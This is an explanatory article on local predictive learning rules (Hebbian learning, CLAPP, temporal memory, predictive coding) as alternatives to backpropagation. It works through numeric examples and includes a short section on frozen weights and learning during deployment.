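# Local predictive learning rules and learning during deployment

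## What is a local predictive learning rule?

A neural network is a set of computing units joined by connections, and it learns by changing the strengths of those connections. A learning rule is the formula for the change. A local predictive learning rule calculates the change to each connection using only signals present at that connection, and the change depends on how well a prediction matched the data that then arrived. Neuroscientists study these rules as accounts of how the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, might learn. Engineers study them as alternatives to backpropagation, the method that trains almost all current AI systems before release, and as a possible way for a system to keep learning while people use it.

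### A network with two weights

A chain of three units is enough to show what a learning rule has to do. Every unit holds a number, its activity. Every connection has a number too, its weight, and multiplies the activity passing through it by that weight. Call the activity of the input unit x and the two weights w₁ and w₂. The middle unit then has activity h = w₁x, and the output unit has activity y = w₂h. (Units in real networks add up many inputs and put the sum through a curved function. The chain does neither.)

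Suppose the output y should equal a target t. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is, and a common choice is half the squared error, L = ½(y − t)². The gradient is the set of slopes of the loss, one per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly and the other weights stayed the same. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope, then repeats this with more data.

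Take x = 2, w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 3 and t = 5. The middle activity is 1, the output is 3 and the loss is 2. The slope for w₂ is (y − t)h = −2. The slope for w₁ needs the chain rule of calculus, because w₁ affects the loss only by way of h and then y:

∂L/∂w₁ = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂h · ∂h/∂w₁ = (y − t) · w₂ · x = −2 · 3 · 2 = −12

Both slopes are negative, so both weights should rise, and w₁ should rise six times as much. Increasing each weight by one hundredth of the size of its slope takes w₁ to 0.62 and w₂ to 3.02. The output moves to about 3.74 and the loss drops from 2 to about 0.79. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which connections should change, and in which direction.

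Backpropagation is a systematic way to do this calculation for a very large number of weights. The network first runs forward, from input to output. The algorithm then compares the output with the target and passes the error back, layer by layer. A unit's error is the sum of the errors at the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and that sum is then multiplied by the slope of the unit's own function. The slope for any weight is the error at its receiving end times the activity at its sending end. Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* that the algorithm computes each unit's error once and reuses it for every weight leading into that unit, so the whole gradient takes about as much computation as one forward run. Changing the weights one at a time to measure each slope would take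 a forward run per weight.

### Why backpropagation is not local

In the formula for w₁, only x is present at the connection. The error y − t is computed at the output, and w₂ belongs to a different connection. In a deep network, the error at an early unit depends on all the weights downstream of it. The algorithm also has to store x and h from the forward pass until the error comes back. The backward pass is a separate operation that cannot start until the forward pass has finished.

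None of this is very difficult for a computer, but it seems to be for a brain. Montanari and colleagues point out that neural circuits run continuously, without clearly separate phases for computing and learning. They also note that the backward pass would require backward connections with the same strengths as the forward ones, for which there is little anatomical evidence. In *A Theory of Local Learning*, Baldi and Sadowski (2015) illustrate the distances by enlarging everything a million times. At that scale, a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, is the size of a fist, and the tennis racket it should help control is 1,000 miles away.

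### What counts as local

Locality has a spatial and a temporal part. *NeuroTrain* (Caviglia, Marostica and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods for networks whose units communicate in brief pulses, defines both. A rule is local in space if it computes the change in a connection's strength from variables physically present at that connection, meaning the activity on either side of it. The rule may also use one signal broadcast across the network, such as a reward, provided that the connection does not have to wait for a network-wide operation to finish before changing. A rule is local in time if each change depends only on what is available at that moment. A connection may keep a small running summary of its recent past, called an eligibility trace, but the system may not store the full history and replay it.

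How strictly to define "local" is partly a convention. *NeuroTrain* elsewhere uses "local learning" more loosely, for rules that draw on signals within a whole layer. *Derivation of Hebb's rule* is stricter and lets the change in a connection depend only on variables belonging to the two neurons it joins. One of the paper's own rules fails this test, but only because one factor is a sum that depends on how the network around the neuron is wired. Replacing the sum with a constant makes the rule local, and it still arrives at the same final weights. Baldi and Sadowski argue that a claim of locality means little until one has said which variables count as local. If the error that backpropagation delivers to a unit counts, then backpropagation is a local rule, because its last step multiplies two quantities available at the connection. The objection to calling it local is about how one of those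 quantities, the error, reached the unit.

The simplest local rule is Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. He proposed in 1949 that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth process makes it better at doing so. Baldi and Sadowski remark that his book contains no equation. The usual modern version changes each weight in proportion to the product of the activities of the two units it connects. If activities can only be 0 or 1, the product is 1 when both units are active and 0 otherwise, so weights can grow but never shrink. Practical versions therefore add a term that reduces the weights.

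### Local, online, predictive

Being local, being online and being predictive are in principle separate properties of a learning rule, though writers on brain-like learning often conflate them. A rule is online if it updates after each new piece of data, in the order the data arrive. It is predictive if the change depends on how a prediction compares with the data that follow, rather than with a label that a person has attached. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of how networks compute and learn, lists the scope of an update, its timing and the source of its objective as separate attributes of each method.

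| Method | Signals used | When weights change | What drives the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation on labelled images | Global | Usually after a batch of examples | Human labels |
| Backpropagation in a language model | Global | Usually after a batch of examples | The next word |
| Real-time recurrent learning | Global | At every time step | Any target |
| Delta rule at an output unit | Local | After each example | Labels |
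| Equilibrium propagation | Local | After the network has settled twice | Labels |
| Hebbian learning | Local | At every moment | Joint activity |
| CLAPP | Local, plus one broadcast signal | At every moment | The network's own next activity |

Real-time recurrent learning is online but not local. It applies to recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another so that past inputs affect present activity. These networks are usually trained with backpropagation through time, which treats each time step as another layer, stores the activities from all of them and works backwards through the record. Real-time recurrent learning instead keeps, for every weight, a running estimate of how each unit's present activity would differ if that weight had been slightly different. It updates these estimates at each step from their previous values, so it needs no record of past activity. According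 to *A Unified Framework of Online Learning Algorithms for Training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marschall, Cho and Savin, 2019), a network of n units has about n² weights and therefore needs about n³ estimates. A network of a thousand units would need a billion estimates to train a million weights. Marschall, Cho and Savin know of no biological mechanism that could store a number for each pairing of a synapse with a neuron.

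Equilibrium propagation has the opposite combination of properties. The network runs until its activities stop changing. The algorithm then nudges the output slightly towards the correct answer and lets the network settle again. For each weight, it multiplies the activities at the two ends of the connection in each settled state, and changes the weight according to the difference between the two products. All of this information is available at the connection, and for a very small nudge the result equals the true gradient, as Montanari and colleagues show. But the method needs a label for every example. It also needs time to settle, and for that reason Illing, Ventura and colleagues (2020), in *Local plasticity rules can learn deep representations using self-supervised contrastive predictions*, judge it and its relatives unsuitable for online learning from quickly varying inputs.

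Learning is predictive, in the narrower sense used here, when the target comes with the data and nobody has to supply it. The word "predictive" causes the most confusion because machine-learning writers also routinely call the gap between a network's output and a human label a prediction error. *Predictive learning*, an online introduction to the idea in brains and machines, contrasts image classifiers of the ImageNet type, which needed people to label each picture, with language models, which learn to predict the next word in ordinary text, where the answer is already in the text. Language models are the most successful predictive learners ever built, and they learn by backpropagation, so predictive learning does not require a local rule. Some local rules are also not predictive. The delta rule, for example, changes each weight into an output unit in proportion to the error at that unit,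 but a teacher has to supply the right answer.

CLAPP, the rule that Illing and colleagues propose, combines all three properties. It uses the fact that what an animal sees changes smoothly while its gaze rests on an object and abruptly when its eyes jump to another one. A layer of units predicts its own activity a moment ahead. In the biological reading, that prediction reaches each neuron through its apical dendrite, a long upper branch that receives much of the feedback from other areas. The change in a weight is proportional to a product of the prediction arriving at the receiving neuron, terms for the activity at both ends of the connection, and a broadcast signal that indicates whether the eyes have just jumped. Learning pulls the prediction and the next activity together unless the eyes have just jumped, in which case it pushes them apart. Pushing them apart stops the network from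 settling on a constant output, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. No person provides labels, but the eye-movement signal is mathematically a label with two values. CLAPP therefore still seems to need a teaching signal, but one that the animal can supply itself, since it has information about its own eye movements.

Only a minority of engineering work uses rules of this kind. Al Mubasher and Awad classified 32 combinations of network type and learning method and found that half used exact global gradients. They caution that they chose these examples, so the count does not measure the whole literature. More broadly, they found that the largest systems demonstrated so far still depend on backpropagation or closely related methods.

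### Training, release and frozen weights

Most AI products don't learn while people use them. A developer trains a network on a large body of data, tests it and releases it. The weights are then frozen, meaning they stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic's page for programmers who build on its Claude language models, says that each identifier refers to one fixed set of weights and that an updated model gets a new identifier. Behaviour can still shift a little, because Anthropic may change the surrounding software, such as the safety classifiers or the procedure that picks each word from the model's output.

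A frozen model can still use new information. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes freezing to the cost and complexity of constant retraining, and concludes that if the weights are fixed, all adaptation has to come through the input. Part of that input is the text in the context window, which is limited to what a model can take in at one time. A user who pastes in a manual will get better answers about the machine it describes. The manual changes the activities inside the network but not the weights, so the benefit disappears when the text is removed.

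External memory makes such information last. Anthropic offers a tool with which Claude can create, read and edit files that persist between conversations, on storage that the developer controls. The model's weights stay the same. *Learning on the Job* (The Memory Company, 2026) paired two frozen models with a store of written rules distilled from earlier successes, failures and corrections. The models' success rates rose as the store filled, but stayed flat without it. Judging by its name, the company may have an interest in showing that memory helps. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) shows that if a system appends each lesson to its notes and rereads them all, the text it must process grows in proportion to the number of lessons, whereas retrieving a limited selection keeps the amount constant.

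*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a change to a system as learning if it lasts, whether it is in the weights or in an external store. Extra computation that improves one answer but leaves the system as it was does not count. By this test, many products already learn in use. The narrower term "learning during deployment" covers only lasting changes to the weights, made from data that the system meets while in use. The distinction matters in practice because a person can read a file of notes and delete a line, but cannot do the same with a change spread across millions of weights. Such a change may also affect answers on subjects unrelated to the data that caused it.

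Local rules seem well suited to this narrower kind of learning, since a connection that needs no backward pass and no stored history could in principle change whenever data arrive. But real-time recurrent learning is online without being local, and equilibrium propagation is local without being online, so a rule can have either property without the other. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in a released model is the loss of certification, and that computing time matters less. Benchmark results, safety reviews and outside approvals all apply to one specific set of weights, and they no longer describe the system once those weights change. It is therefore an open question whether locality is what makes learning during use possible, and whether such learning is desirable at all.

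## How does a single unit learn from predictions that come true?

The simplest way to learn from predictions is to keep several predictors, each with a weight, and shift weight towards those that predicted well. After each event, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability that its predictor gave to what happened, then divides all the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.

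Suppose three weather forecasters, P, Q and R, have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They give rain probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, and it rains. Multiplying each forecaster's weight by their probability gives 0.10, 0.18 and 0.10, which add up to 0.38. This sum is also the combined forecast, the weighted average of the three probabilities. Dividing each product by 0.38 gives new weights of about 0.26, 0.47 and 0.26. A forecaster therefore gains weight by giving the event a higher probability than the combined forecast, and loses weight by giving it a lower one. R gained weight with a forecast of only 0.5 because the combined forecast was 0.38.

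This is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, with the weights as degrees of belief. If N predictors start with equal weights, the rule guarantees that the total log loss of the combined forecast exceeds that of the best single predictor by at most ln N, whatever the events and however long the sequence. The log loss of a forecast is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so it is 0 if that probability was 1 and large if it was close to 0. The excess, called regret, is at most about 1.1 with three predictors and about 13.8 with a million.

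*Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence* (2021) gives a short proof. Each divisor, such as the 0.38 above, is the probability that the combined forecast gave to one event, so the product of all the divisors is the probability it gave to the whole sequence. This product also equals the sum, over all predictors, of each predictor's starting weight times the probability it gave to the whole sequence. Because the terms are positive, the sum is at least as large as any one of them. With equal starting weights, the combined forecast therefore gave the sequence at least 1/N of the probability that the best predictor gave it, and taking logarithms turns the factor 1/N into ln N. With unequal weights, ln(1/w) replaces ln N for a predictor that starts at weight w, which for Q is about 1.2.

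Bayes' rule belongs to a family of rules that differ in how sharply the weights respond to success. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) describes the extreme case, in which all the weight goes to the predictor with the best record so far. This works well when one predictor is consistently better. But if two predictors take turns being right, the one with the better record can be the one about to fail, and the method can then lose in almost every round while each predictor loses in only half of them.

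Multiplying a weight by its own predictor's probability is a local operation, but dividing by the sum is not, because the sum includes every other weight and probability, and no weight can reach its new value until the sum is complete. Leaving out the division would keep the ratios between the weights correct, but the weights would shrink. If every event multiplied their sum by 0.38, the sum would be about 10⁻⁴² after a hundred events, and it is hard to see how a synapse could store strengths that small.

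### Hierarchical temporal memory

Hierarchical temporal memory, a model of the cortex from the company Numenta, avoids the sum by using fixed steps. It strengthens connections by a fixed amount after a correct prediction and weakens them by a smaller fixed amount after a wrong one. *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses* (Hawkins and Ahmad, 2016) describes the part of the model that learns sequences, usually called temporal memory. Hawkins and Ahmad both worked for Numenta, which holds patents relevant to the work.

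A cell in this model has two main sets of synapses. Those near the cell body carry the current input, such as a letter or a musical note, and can make the cell fire. Those further out carry signals from other cells in the same layer and are grouped on stretches of dendrite called segments. A segment becomes active when more than about 15 of its working synapses receive signals from firing cells. An active segment raises the cell's voltage slightly without making it fire, and the model treats this as a prediction that the cell will fire at the next step.

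The cells form small groups, or mini-columns, whose members all respond to the same input. When that input arrives, any cell that has made a prediction fires first and silences the rest of its mini-column. If no cell in the mini-column has made a prediction, they all fire. An expected input therefore activates far fewer cells than a surprising one. Which cells fire also depends on the inputs that came before. After the network has learned the sequences ABCD and XBCY, the letter C activates the same mini-columns in both, but different cells within them, so the network predicts D after ABC and Y after XBC.

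Each synapse has a permanence, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how far the synapse has grown. Above a threshold it transmits at full strength, and otherwise not at all. After every step the rule makes these changes:

- If a segment predicted that its cell would fire, and the cell fired, the segment's synapses from cells that were active one step earlier gain permanence. Its other synapses lose permanence.
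- If no cell in an active mini-column had made a prediction, the rule picks the cell whose segment came closest to doing so and changes that segment in the same way.
- If a segment predicted that its cell would fire, and the cell stayed silent, the segment's synapses lose a very small amount.

*Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model* (Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins, 2015) gives values for all of these quantities. New synapses start with a permanence of 0.21, and the threshold is 0.5. The gain and the loss on a correct prediction are both 0.1, and the loss after a wrong prediction is 0.01. For example, a segment on one of the cells for B might have 20 new synapses from cells that fire for A. All 20 receive the same signals, so their permanences change together.

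| Presentation of A | What follows | Did the segment predict B? | Permanence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | No | 0.21 (new synapses) |
| 2 | B | No | 0.31 |
| 3 | B | No | 0.41 |
| 4 | B | No | 0.51 |
| 5 | B | Yes | 0.61 |
| 6 | C | Yes, wrongly | 0.60 |
| 7 | B | Yes | 0.70 |

The synapses cross the threshold on the fourth presentation, so the fifth A is the first to produce a prediction. Hawkins and Ahmad see the delay as an advantage because a new pattern may be noise or the start of a trend. The network begins to record the pattern immediately but acts on it only after several repetitions.

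They tested the rule on a stream of six-element sequences mixed with random elements, where the best possible average accuracy was 50%. The network reached that level after about 2,500 elements. A version with one cell per mini-column, which cannot represent context, reached about 33%. But the memory for context is fragile. When Cui and colleagues replaced one element inside each learned sequence with a random symbol, accuracy on the final element dropped from 100% to about 50%, the same as a network without context would achieve.

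Most of the rule is local, because it uses the activity at both ends of a synapse and the state of the segment the synapse is on. The exception is choosing one cell from a mini-column when none of its cells made a prediction, because this requires comparing them. Bouhadjar, Wouters and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the model with more realistic neurons in *Sequence learning, prediction, and replay in networks of spiking neurons* and found this step difficult to reconcile with biology. Inhibitory circuits might make the choice, but they would need extremely fast synapses and finely tuned parameters.

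### A neuron that predicts its own inputs

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive their rule from any objective, and that other formulas might work as well or better. In *Sequence anticipation and spike-timing-dependent plasticity emerge from a predictive learning rule*, Saponati and Vinck (2023) instead specified what a neuron should predict and derived the rule that improves the prediction.

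Their neuron has a voltage v and many inputs xᵢ, each with a weight wᵢ. At every time step the voltage keeps most of its previous value and adds the new inputs:

vₜ = αvₜ₋₁ + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ,ₜ

The constant α is slightly less than 1, so the voltage is a running summary of recent inputs. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, and the model subtracts a fixed amount from the voltage at the next step.

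The model uses this summary to predict each input i as vₜ₋₁wᵢ, so the weight wᵢ determines both how strongly the input drives the voltage and how much of that input the voltage predicts. The prediction error is εᵢ = xᵢ,ₜ − vₜ₋₁wᵢ, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, L = ½Σᵢεᵢ².

Gradient descent needs the slope of L for each weight, and a weight affects L by two routes. The direct route is through the prediction for its own input, which contributes a slope of −εᵢvₜ₋₁. The indirect route is through the voltage, which enters the predictions for all the inputs. The slope of L with respect to the voltage is −Σⱼεⱼwⱼ. Call the sum E, so that this slope is −E. The effect of wᵢ on the voltage is a fading trace of input i, which follows pᵢ,ₜ = αpᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + xᵢ,ₜ if one ignores the effect of spikes, as Saponati and Vinck do. The indirect route therefore contributes −Epᵢ,ₜ₋₁. Adding the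 two slopes and stepping against them gives the rule, with η as the size of the step:

Δwᵢ = η(εᵢvₜ₋₁ + Epᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

Substituting the definition of εᵢ turns the direct part into xᵢ,ₜvₜ₋₁ − v²ₜ₋₁wᵢ. The first term is Hebbian and strengthens an input that arrives when the voltage is already high. The second term grows with the weight, and subtracting it keeps the weight from increasing without limit. The part with E assigns credit to earlier inputs. When more input arrives than the voltage predicted, E is usually positive, and the rule strengthens inputs that arrived shortly before, because a higher voltage would have improved the prediction.

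Suppose two inputs have weights of 0.5, the voltage starts at zero, and input 1 arrives one step before input 2. When input 2 arrives, the voltage is 0.5 and the model predicts 0.25 for both inputs. The errors are −0.25 for input 1, which is now absent, and 0.75 for input 2, so E is 0.25. The trace of input 1 is 1 and that of input 2 is 0. Before multiplication by η, the weight of input 1 changes by −0.125 + 0.25 = 0.125, so it increases even though the input is absent, and the weight of input 2 increases by 0.375. Over the next few steps, the model uses the leftover voltage to predict inputs that do not come, and both weights fall. Which weight ends up larger depends on many repetitions and on when the neuron fires.

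In Saponati and Vinck's simulations, the neuron usually came to rely on the earlier input. They repeatedly presented two inputs 4 ms apart. The earlier input gained weight, the later one lost weight, and the neuron came to fire before the later input arrived. They then used 100 inputs that fired one after another over 200 ms, and added random shifts in timing, random background firing and another 100 inputs that carried no pattern. At first the neuron fired throughout the sequence. By the end of training it fired at the start, and nearly all the credit had gone to the first input.

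The rule works online. Each synapse needs only its own input, weight and trace, plus the voltage and E, which all the synapses on the cell share. E is a sum over all the inputs, like the divisor in Bayes' rule, but these inputs all belong to one cell, where voltage or chemical signals could carry the result. Saponati and Vinck concede that synapses far out on the dendrites may have no direct access to the voltage at the cell body. The online version is an approximation that is accurate only if weights change much more slowly than voltages. This seems reasonable for real neurons, where voltages change over 1 to 10 ms and synapses over hundreds of milliseconds.

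### How spike timing enters

In many laboratory experiments, a synapse becomes stronger if its input arrives a few milliseconds before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if the input arrives just after. Neuroscientists call this spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Many models build in the curve relating spike timing to the change in synaptic strength. Saponati and Vinck left this curve out and tested whether it would appear anyway.

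Saponati and Vinck gave the simulated neuron one input strong enough to make it fire and one too weak to do so, and varied the delay between them. The weak input gained weight when it came first and lost weight when it came second, and the change depended on the delay much as it does in measurements. When the weak input comes first, it gains weight because its trace is still high when the strong input arrives unpredicted and makes the sum E positive. More generally, they explain that sudden, unpredicted rises in voltage favour strengthening, while sustained ones favour weakening.

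The model also reproduced some less tidy results. Firing the neuron in faster bursts after the weak input strengthened the synapse more. Adding spikes to a pairing that would normally weaken the synapse strengthened it instead, as did repeating the pairings at a high rate. Synapses that started out strong tended to weaken under a protocol that strengthened weak ones. For some starting weights, the curve became symmetric, so the order of the spikes no longer mattered. Experimenters have reported such curves too.

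This is good evidence that one predictive objective can produce many of the known timing effects. It is weaker evidence that neurons follow this objective, because other rules also produce timing curves and the measurements come from tissue kept alive outside the brain. The model predicts that an input that now makes a neuron fire will gradually lose strength if other inputs reliably arrive before it, and experimenters could check this in a living animal.

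### Rewarding a match and reducing an error

Saponati and Vinck's rule and the temporal memory rule both strengthen connections that predict well, but they respond differently when a prediction comes true. A match-rewarding rule strengthens a connection after every correct prediction. An error-reducing rule, such as the delta rule, changes the connection in proportion to the prediction error, so an outcome that the unit already predicted well has little effect.

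Suppose a single cue is sometimes followed by an event, and let the weight w be the predicted probability of that event. Let y be 1 if the event follows and 0 if it does not. With a step size of 0.1, the simplest match-rewarding rule is Δw = 0.1y and the simplest error-reducing rule is Δw = 0.1(y − w). When w is 0.9 and the event follows, the match-rewarding rule adds 0.1 to w and the error-reducing rule adds 0.01. If the event does not follow, the match-rewarding rule leaves w unchanged and the error-reducing rule subtracts 0.09.

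If the event follows a fraction q of the cues, the error-reducing rule changes the weight w by an average of 0.1(q − w) per cue. This is zero when w equals q, so over many cues the weight settles close to q. The match-rewarding rule changes the weight by an average of 0.1q per cue, which is positive unless the event never happens, so the weight keeps rising.

Temporal memory is closer to the match-rewarding end. If B follows A with probability q, the average change in permanence each time A occurs is 0.1q − 0.01(1 − q), which is positive whenever q is greater than 1/11. The permanence drifts up towards its maximum of 1 whether B follows A nine times out of ten or only two times out of ten. The network learns that B can follow A but not how likely it is. To forecast taxi demand in New York, Cui and colleagues needed probabilities, so they attached a separate classifier, which learns by an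 error-reducing rule, to the network's output.

Single neurons could plausibly use such rules as well. In *Prospective Coding by Spiking Neurons*, Brea, Gaál and colleagues (2016) model a neuron whose dendrite predicts how fast the cell body will fire. A synapse on the dendrite strengthens in proportion to the actual firing rate and weakens in proportion to the predicted one. If both changes use the same time window, the dendrite learns to predict the present firing rate, as in an earlier rule by Urbanczik and Senn. If the window for strengthening is slightly longer, the dendrite learns to predict future firing. The neuron then begins to fire a little before the event, and still earlier inputs learn to predict that firing, so the prediction gradually moves earlier in time. In one simulation, extending the window by a filter of only 9 ms produced a rise in firing with a time constant of 600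 ms. When the event followed in only half the trials, the rise was smaller, as a rule that reduces prediction error requires. Luczak's rule, in which a neuron predicts its own later activity, is also of this type.

Some learning rules respond to errors but predict poorly. The perceptron gives a yes-or-no answer and shifts its weights by a fixed step whenever the answer is wrong. If an event follows a cue 70% of the time, even the best answer is wrong 30% of the time, so the weights never settle. Logistic regression avoids this by producing a probability and scaling each weight change by the difference between that probability and the outcome. Rao, Legenstein and colleagues (2021) argue in *A normative framework for learning top-down predictions through synaptic plasticity* that measurements from apical dendrites fit a rule that approximates logistic regression.

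### Why rewarding matches is not enough

A rule that only rewards matches favours frequent events, even when the cue doesn't help predict them. Suppose event B occurs 90% of the time, with or without a cue, while event C occurs 20% of the time after the cue and 1% of the time otherwise. The cue gives no information about B but makes C 20 times as likely. If each match adds 0.1 to a connection, the rule adds an average of 0.09 per cue to the connection for B and only 0.02 to the connection for C.

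An error-reducing rule can distinguish B from C if the unit also has an input that is always on. The weights from that input come to match how often each event happens without the cue, 0.9 for B and 0.01 for C. The cue's weights then only need to add the difference the cue makes, so they settle at 0 for B and 0.19 for C.

Setting a maximum weight doesn't rescue the match-rewarding rule. If the weights start at zero and cannot exceed 1, the connection for B reaches the limit after about 11 cues and the connection for C after about 50. From then on they are equal, and the unit has lost what little it knew about the difference. (A unit that predicts its own activity could also collect matches by staying constant, the failure that CLAPP avoids.)

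The same fault makes a sequence memory lose context. Bouhadjar and colleagues trained their network on the sequences ADBE and FDBC. Early in training, all the cells for D fire whenever D appears, and all the cells for B fire whenever B appears. Hebbian strengthening alone would reinforce all the existing synapses from D's cells to B's cells in both sequences. The same cells would end up representing B in both, and the network could not predict whether E or C should come next. Their rule therefore includes two terms that counteract this. The first slightly weakens a cell's outgoing synapses each time it fires, which removes connections that do not support the learned pattern. The second slows the growth of a cell's incoming synapses if the cell makes predictions more often than a target rate, and speeds it up if the cell makes them less often. Bayes' rule creates a similar competition because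 it divides by the sum, so one weight can grow only if another shrinks.

The size of the penalty for a wrong prediction also affects how many continuations a cue can support. In temporal memory, a prediction survives if it comes true more than once in 11 attempts, so on average a cue can support up to ten equally likely continuations. Cui and colleagues tested the network on sequences with two and four possible endings, and it learned to predict all of them. If the penalty were as large as the gain from a correct prediction, a prediction would survive only if it came true more than half the time, and the network would lose all four endings. A very small penalty would leave accidental connections in place for a long time. An error-reducing rule needs no separate setting for the penalty, because the penalty grows with the strength of the prediction. But every synapse then needs access to the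 unit's total prediction, which in Brea and colleagues' model is the voltage of the dendrite.

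## How can local rules train a network with many layers?

A single unit can learn from its predictions when the outcome arrives at the unit itself. In a network with many layers, the outcome often arrives elsewhere, and the activity of a unit several layers away is not enough to determine how that unit should change.

Suppose a chain has an input x = 1, a middle unit h and an output y, with weights w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1 and a target of 1. The middle unit and the output both have an activity of 0.5. The output is too low, so w₁ should rise to make the middle unit more active. If w₂ is −1 instead, the middle activity is still 0.5, but the output is −0.5. A more active middle unit would lower the output further, so w₁ should fall. The activities at the first connection are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those activities can give the correct change in both.

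Broadcasting the output error to every unit doesn't solve the problem, because the error t − y is positive in both cases (0.5 in the first and 1.5 in the second). A broadcast reward can work if the units vary their activity at random, because a rule can then strengthen whatever variation came just before an improvement. But all the units vary at once, so one reward carries little information about any one of them. Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, point out that such models can learn slowly and scale poorly with network size.

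Researchers have tried two broad approaches. The first sends more specific information about the output back to each unit, carried by the activity of separate error units, a change in activity over time, or a voltage in a dendrite. The second gives each layer its own objective, so that the layer can learn without this information.

### Predictive coding networks

A predictive coding network has value units, which hold the activities, and error units. Each error unit computes the difference between one value unit's activity and the activity the previous layer predicts for it. Neuroscientists developed the design as a model of perception, in which the network predicts its sensory input. Whittington and Bogacz adapted it to learn from pairs of inputs and targets.

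The energy of the network is half the sum of all the squared errors. For the chain with w₂ = 1, the errors are ε₁ = h − w₁x at the middle unit and ε₂ = t − w₂h at the output, so the energy is:

F = ½(h − w₁x)² + ½(t − w₂h)²

During learning, the input stays at x and the output stays at the target t. The middle activity is free to move, and it moves down the slope of the energy:

rate of change of h = −ε₁ + w₂ε₂

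The first term pulls h towards the value the input predicts, and the second pulls it towards the value that would produce the target. If h starts at its forward-pass value of 0.5, then ε₁ is 0 and ε₂ is 0.5, so h rises. At 0.75 both errors are 0.25, so the two pulls cancel and h stops changing.

The network then lowers the same energy again, this time by adjusting the weights, which have been fixed until now. Each weight changes by the learning rate times the error at its receiving end times the activity at its sending end. Leaving out the learning rate, the change is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 for w₁ and 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, for w₂. Backpropagation would give 0.5 and 0.25.

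The method also changes w₁ in the right direction when w₂ = −1. The middle activity settles at −0.25, where ε₁ is −0.75, so w₁ falls. Settling gives the middle unit the information it lacked.

Larger networks work the same way. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* gives the general equations, in which each activity changes according to its own error and the errors in the next layer, weighted by the connections to that layer. Every change uses information from adjacent layers only. Whittington and Bogacz add that the network needs no separate signal to turn learning on, because without a target the output is free to move, and all the errors and weight changes settle at zero.

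### When predictive coding matches backpropagation

In the chain, predictive coding changes w₁ by a third more than w₂, while backpropagation changes w₁ by twice as much as w₂. They differ because predictive coding reduces the settled energy and backpropagation reduces the ordinary loss. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) gives the exact relation between the two quantities for linear networks. With one middle layer and one output, the settled energy is the loss divided by 1 plus the sum of the squared output weights. Here the loss is 0.125 and the divisor is 2, so the energy is 0.0625. The energy falls when the loss falls or the divisor grows, and the second effect gives w₂ an extra push upwards.

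The two methods agree when the network already produces the target, because neither changes anything. They can also agree exactly while the network is still making errors, but only if the procedure changes. One such change is the fixed prediction assumption, which keeps all the predictions at their values from a single forward pass while the activities settle. In the chain, the prediction for the middle unit and the output error both stay at 0.5. The middle activity settles at 1.0, so its own error is also 0.5. The network uses the forward-pass activity of 0.5 to update w₂, and the weights change by 0.5 and 0.25, as in backpropagation.

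In *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, Rosenbaum (2021) proved that this version gives exact gradients after as many steps as the network has layers, if the activities start at their forward-pass values and each settling step has size 1. He showed that each error changes only once, in the same order and by the same formula as in backpropagation. He concluded that the procedure is backpropagation "with extra steps" and questioned whether it is any more biologically plausible. It also requires each unit to store its forward-pass value while its activity changes, and local rules should avoid this kind of storage.

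Another exact version lets the predictions change but updates each layer's weights at one set step. *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (2022) explains that the first errors to reach each layer equal backpropagation's if the activities start from the forward pass. In the chain, w₂ changes immediately, while h is still 0.5. Then h takes one full step to 1.0, and w₁ changes. *Reverse Differentiation via Predictive Coding* (2021) describes this method, called zero-divergence inference learning. The timing seems hard to arrange without an external clock. *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation* (2023) found that such variants cannot use less computation than backpropagation.

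Whittington and Bogacz approach agreement less artificially by dividing each unit's error by a variance, which represents the noise assumed at that unit. A large variance at the output weakens the target's influence on the middle activity, which therefore stays close to its forward-pass value. The table shows the effect of a variance of 100 in the chain, with a correspondingly higher learning rate to compensate for the smaller errors.

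| Method | Middle activity after settling | Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.5 (no settling) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Predictive coding | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Predictive coding, output variance of 100 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.25 |
| Predictive coding, fixed predictions | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The match becomes exact only as the variance grows without limit and the errors shrink towards zero. Whittington and Bogacz doubt that spiking neurons could reliably represent errors that small.

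Widening the network has a similar effect without a special variance. Suppose 100 middle units replace the single one, each with an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 0.01. The output is still 0.5, but the divisor is now 1.01 instead of 2. Each unit moves only from 0.5 to about 0.505, and the weight changes come within about 1% of backpropagation's. Innocenti and colleagues proved that the relative difference shrinks in proportion to depth divided by width if the weights and learning rates are scaled suitably. Their proof covers networks without curved functions, but they also measured close agreement in wide convolutional networks and transformers. They suggest that the brain, which is much wider than it is deep, could approximate backpropagation this way. The result assumes that the activities settle fully for every example.

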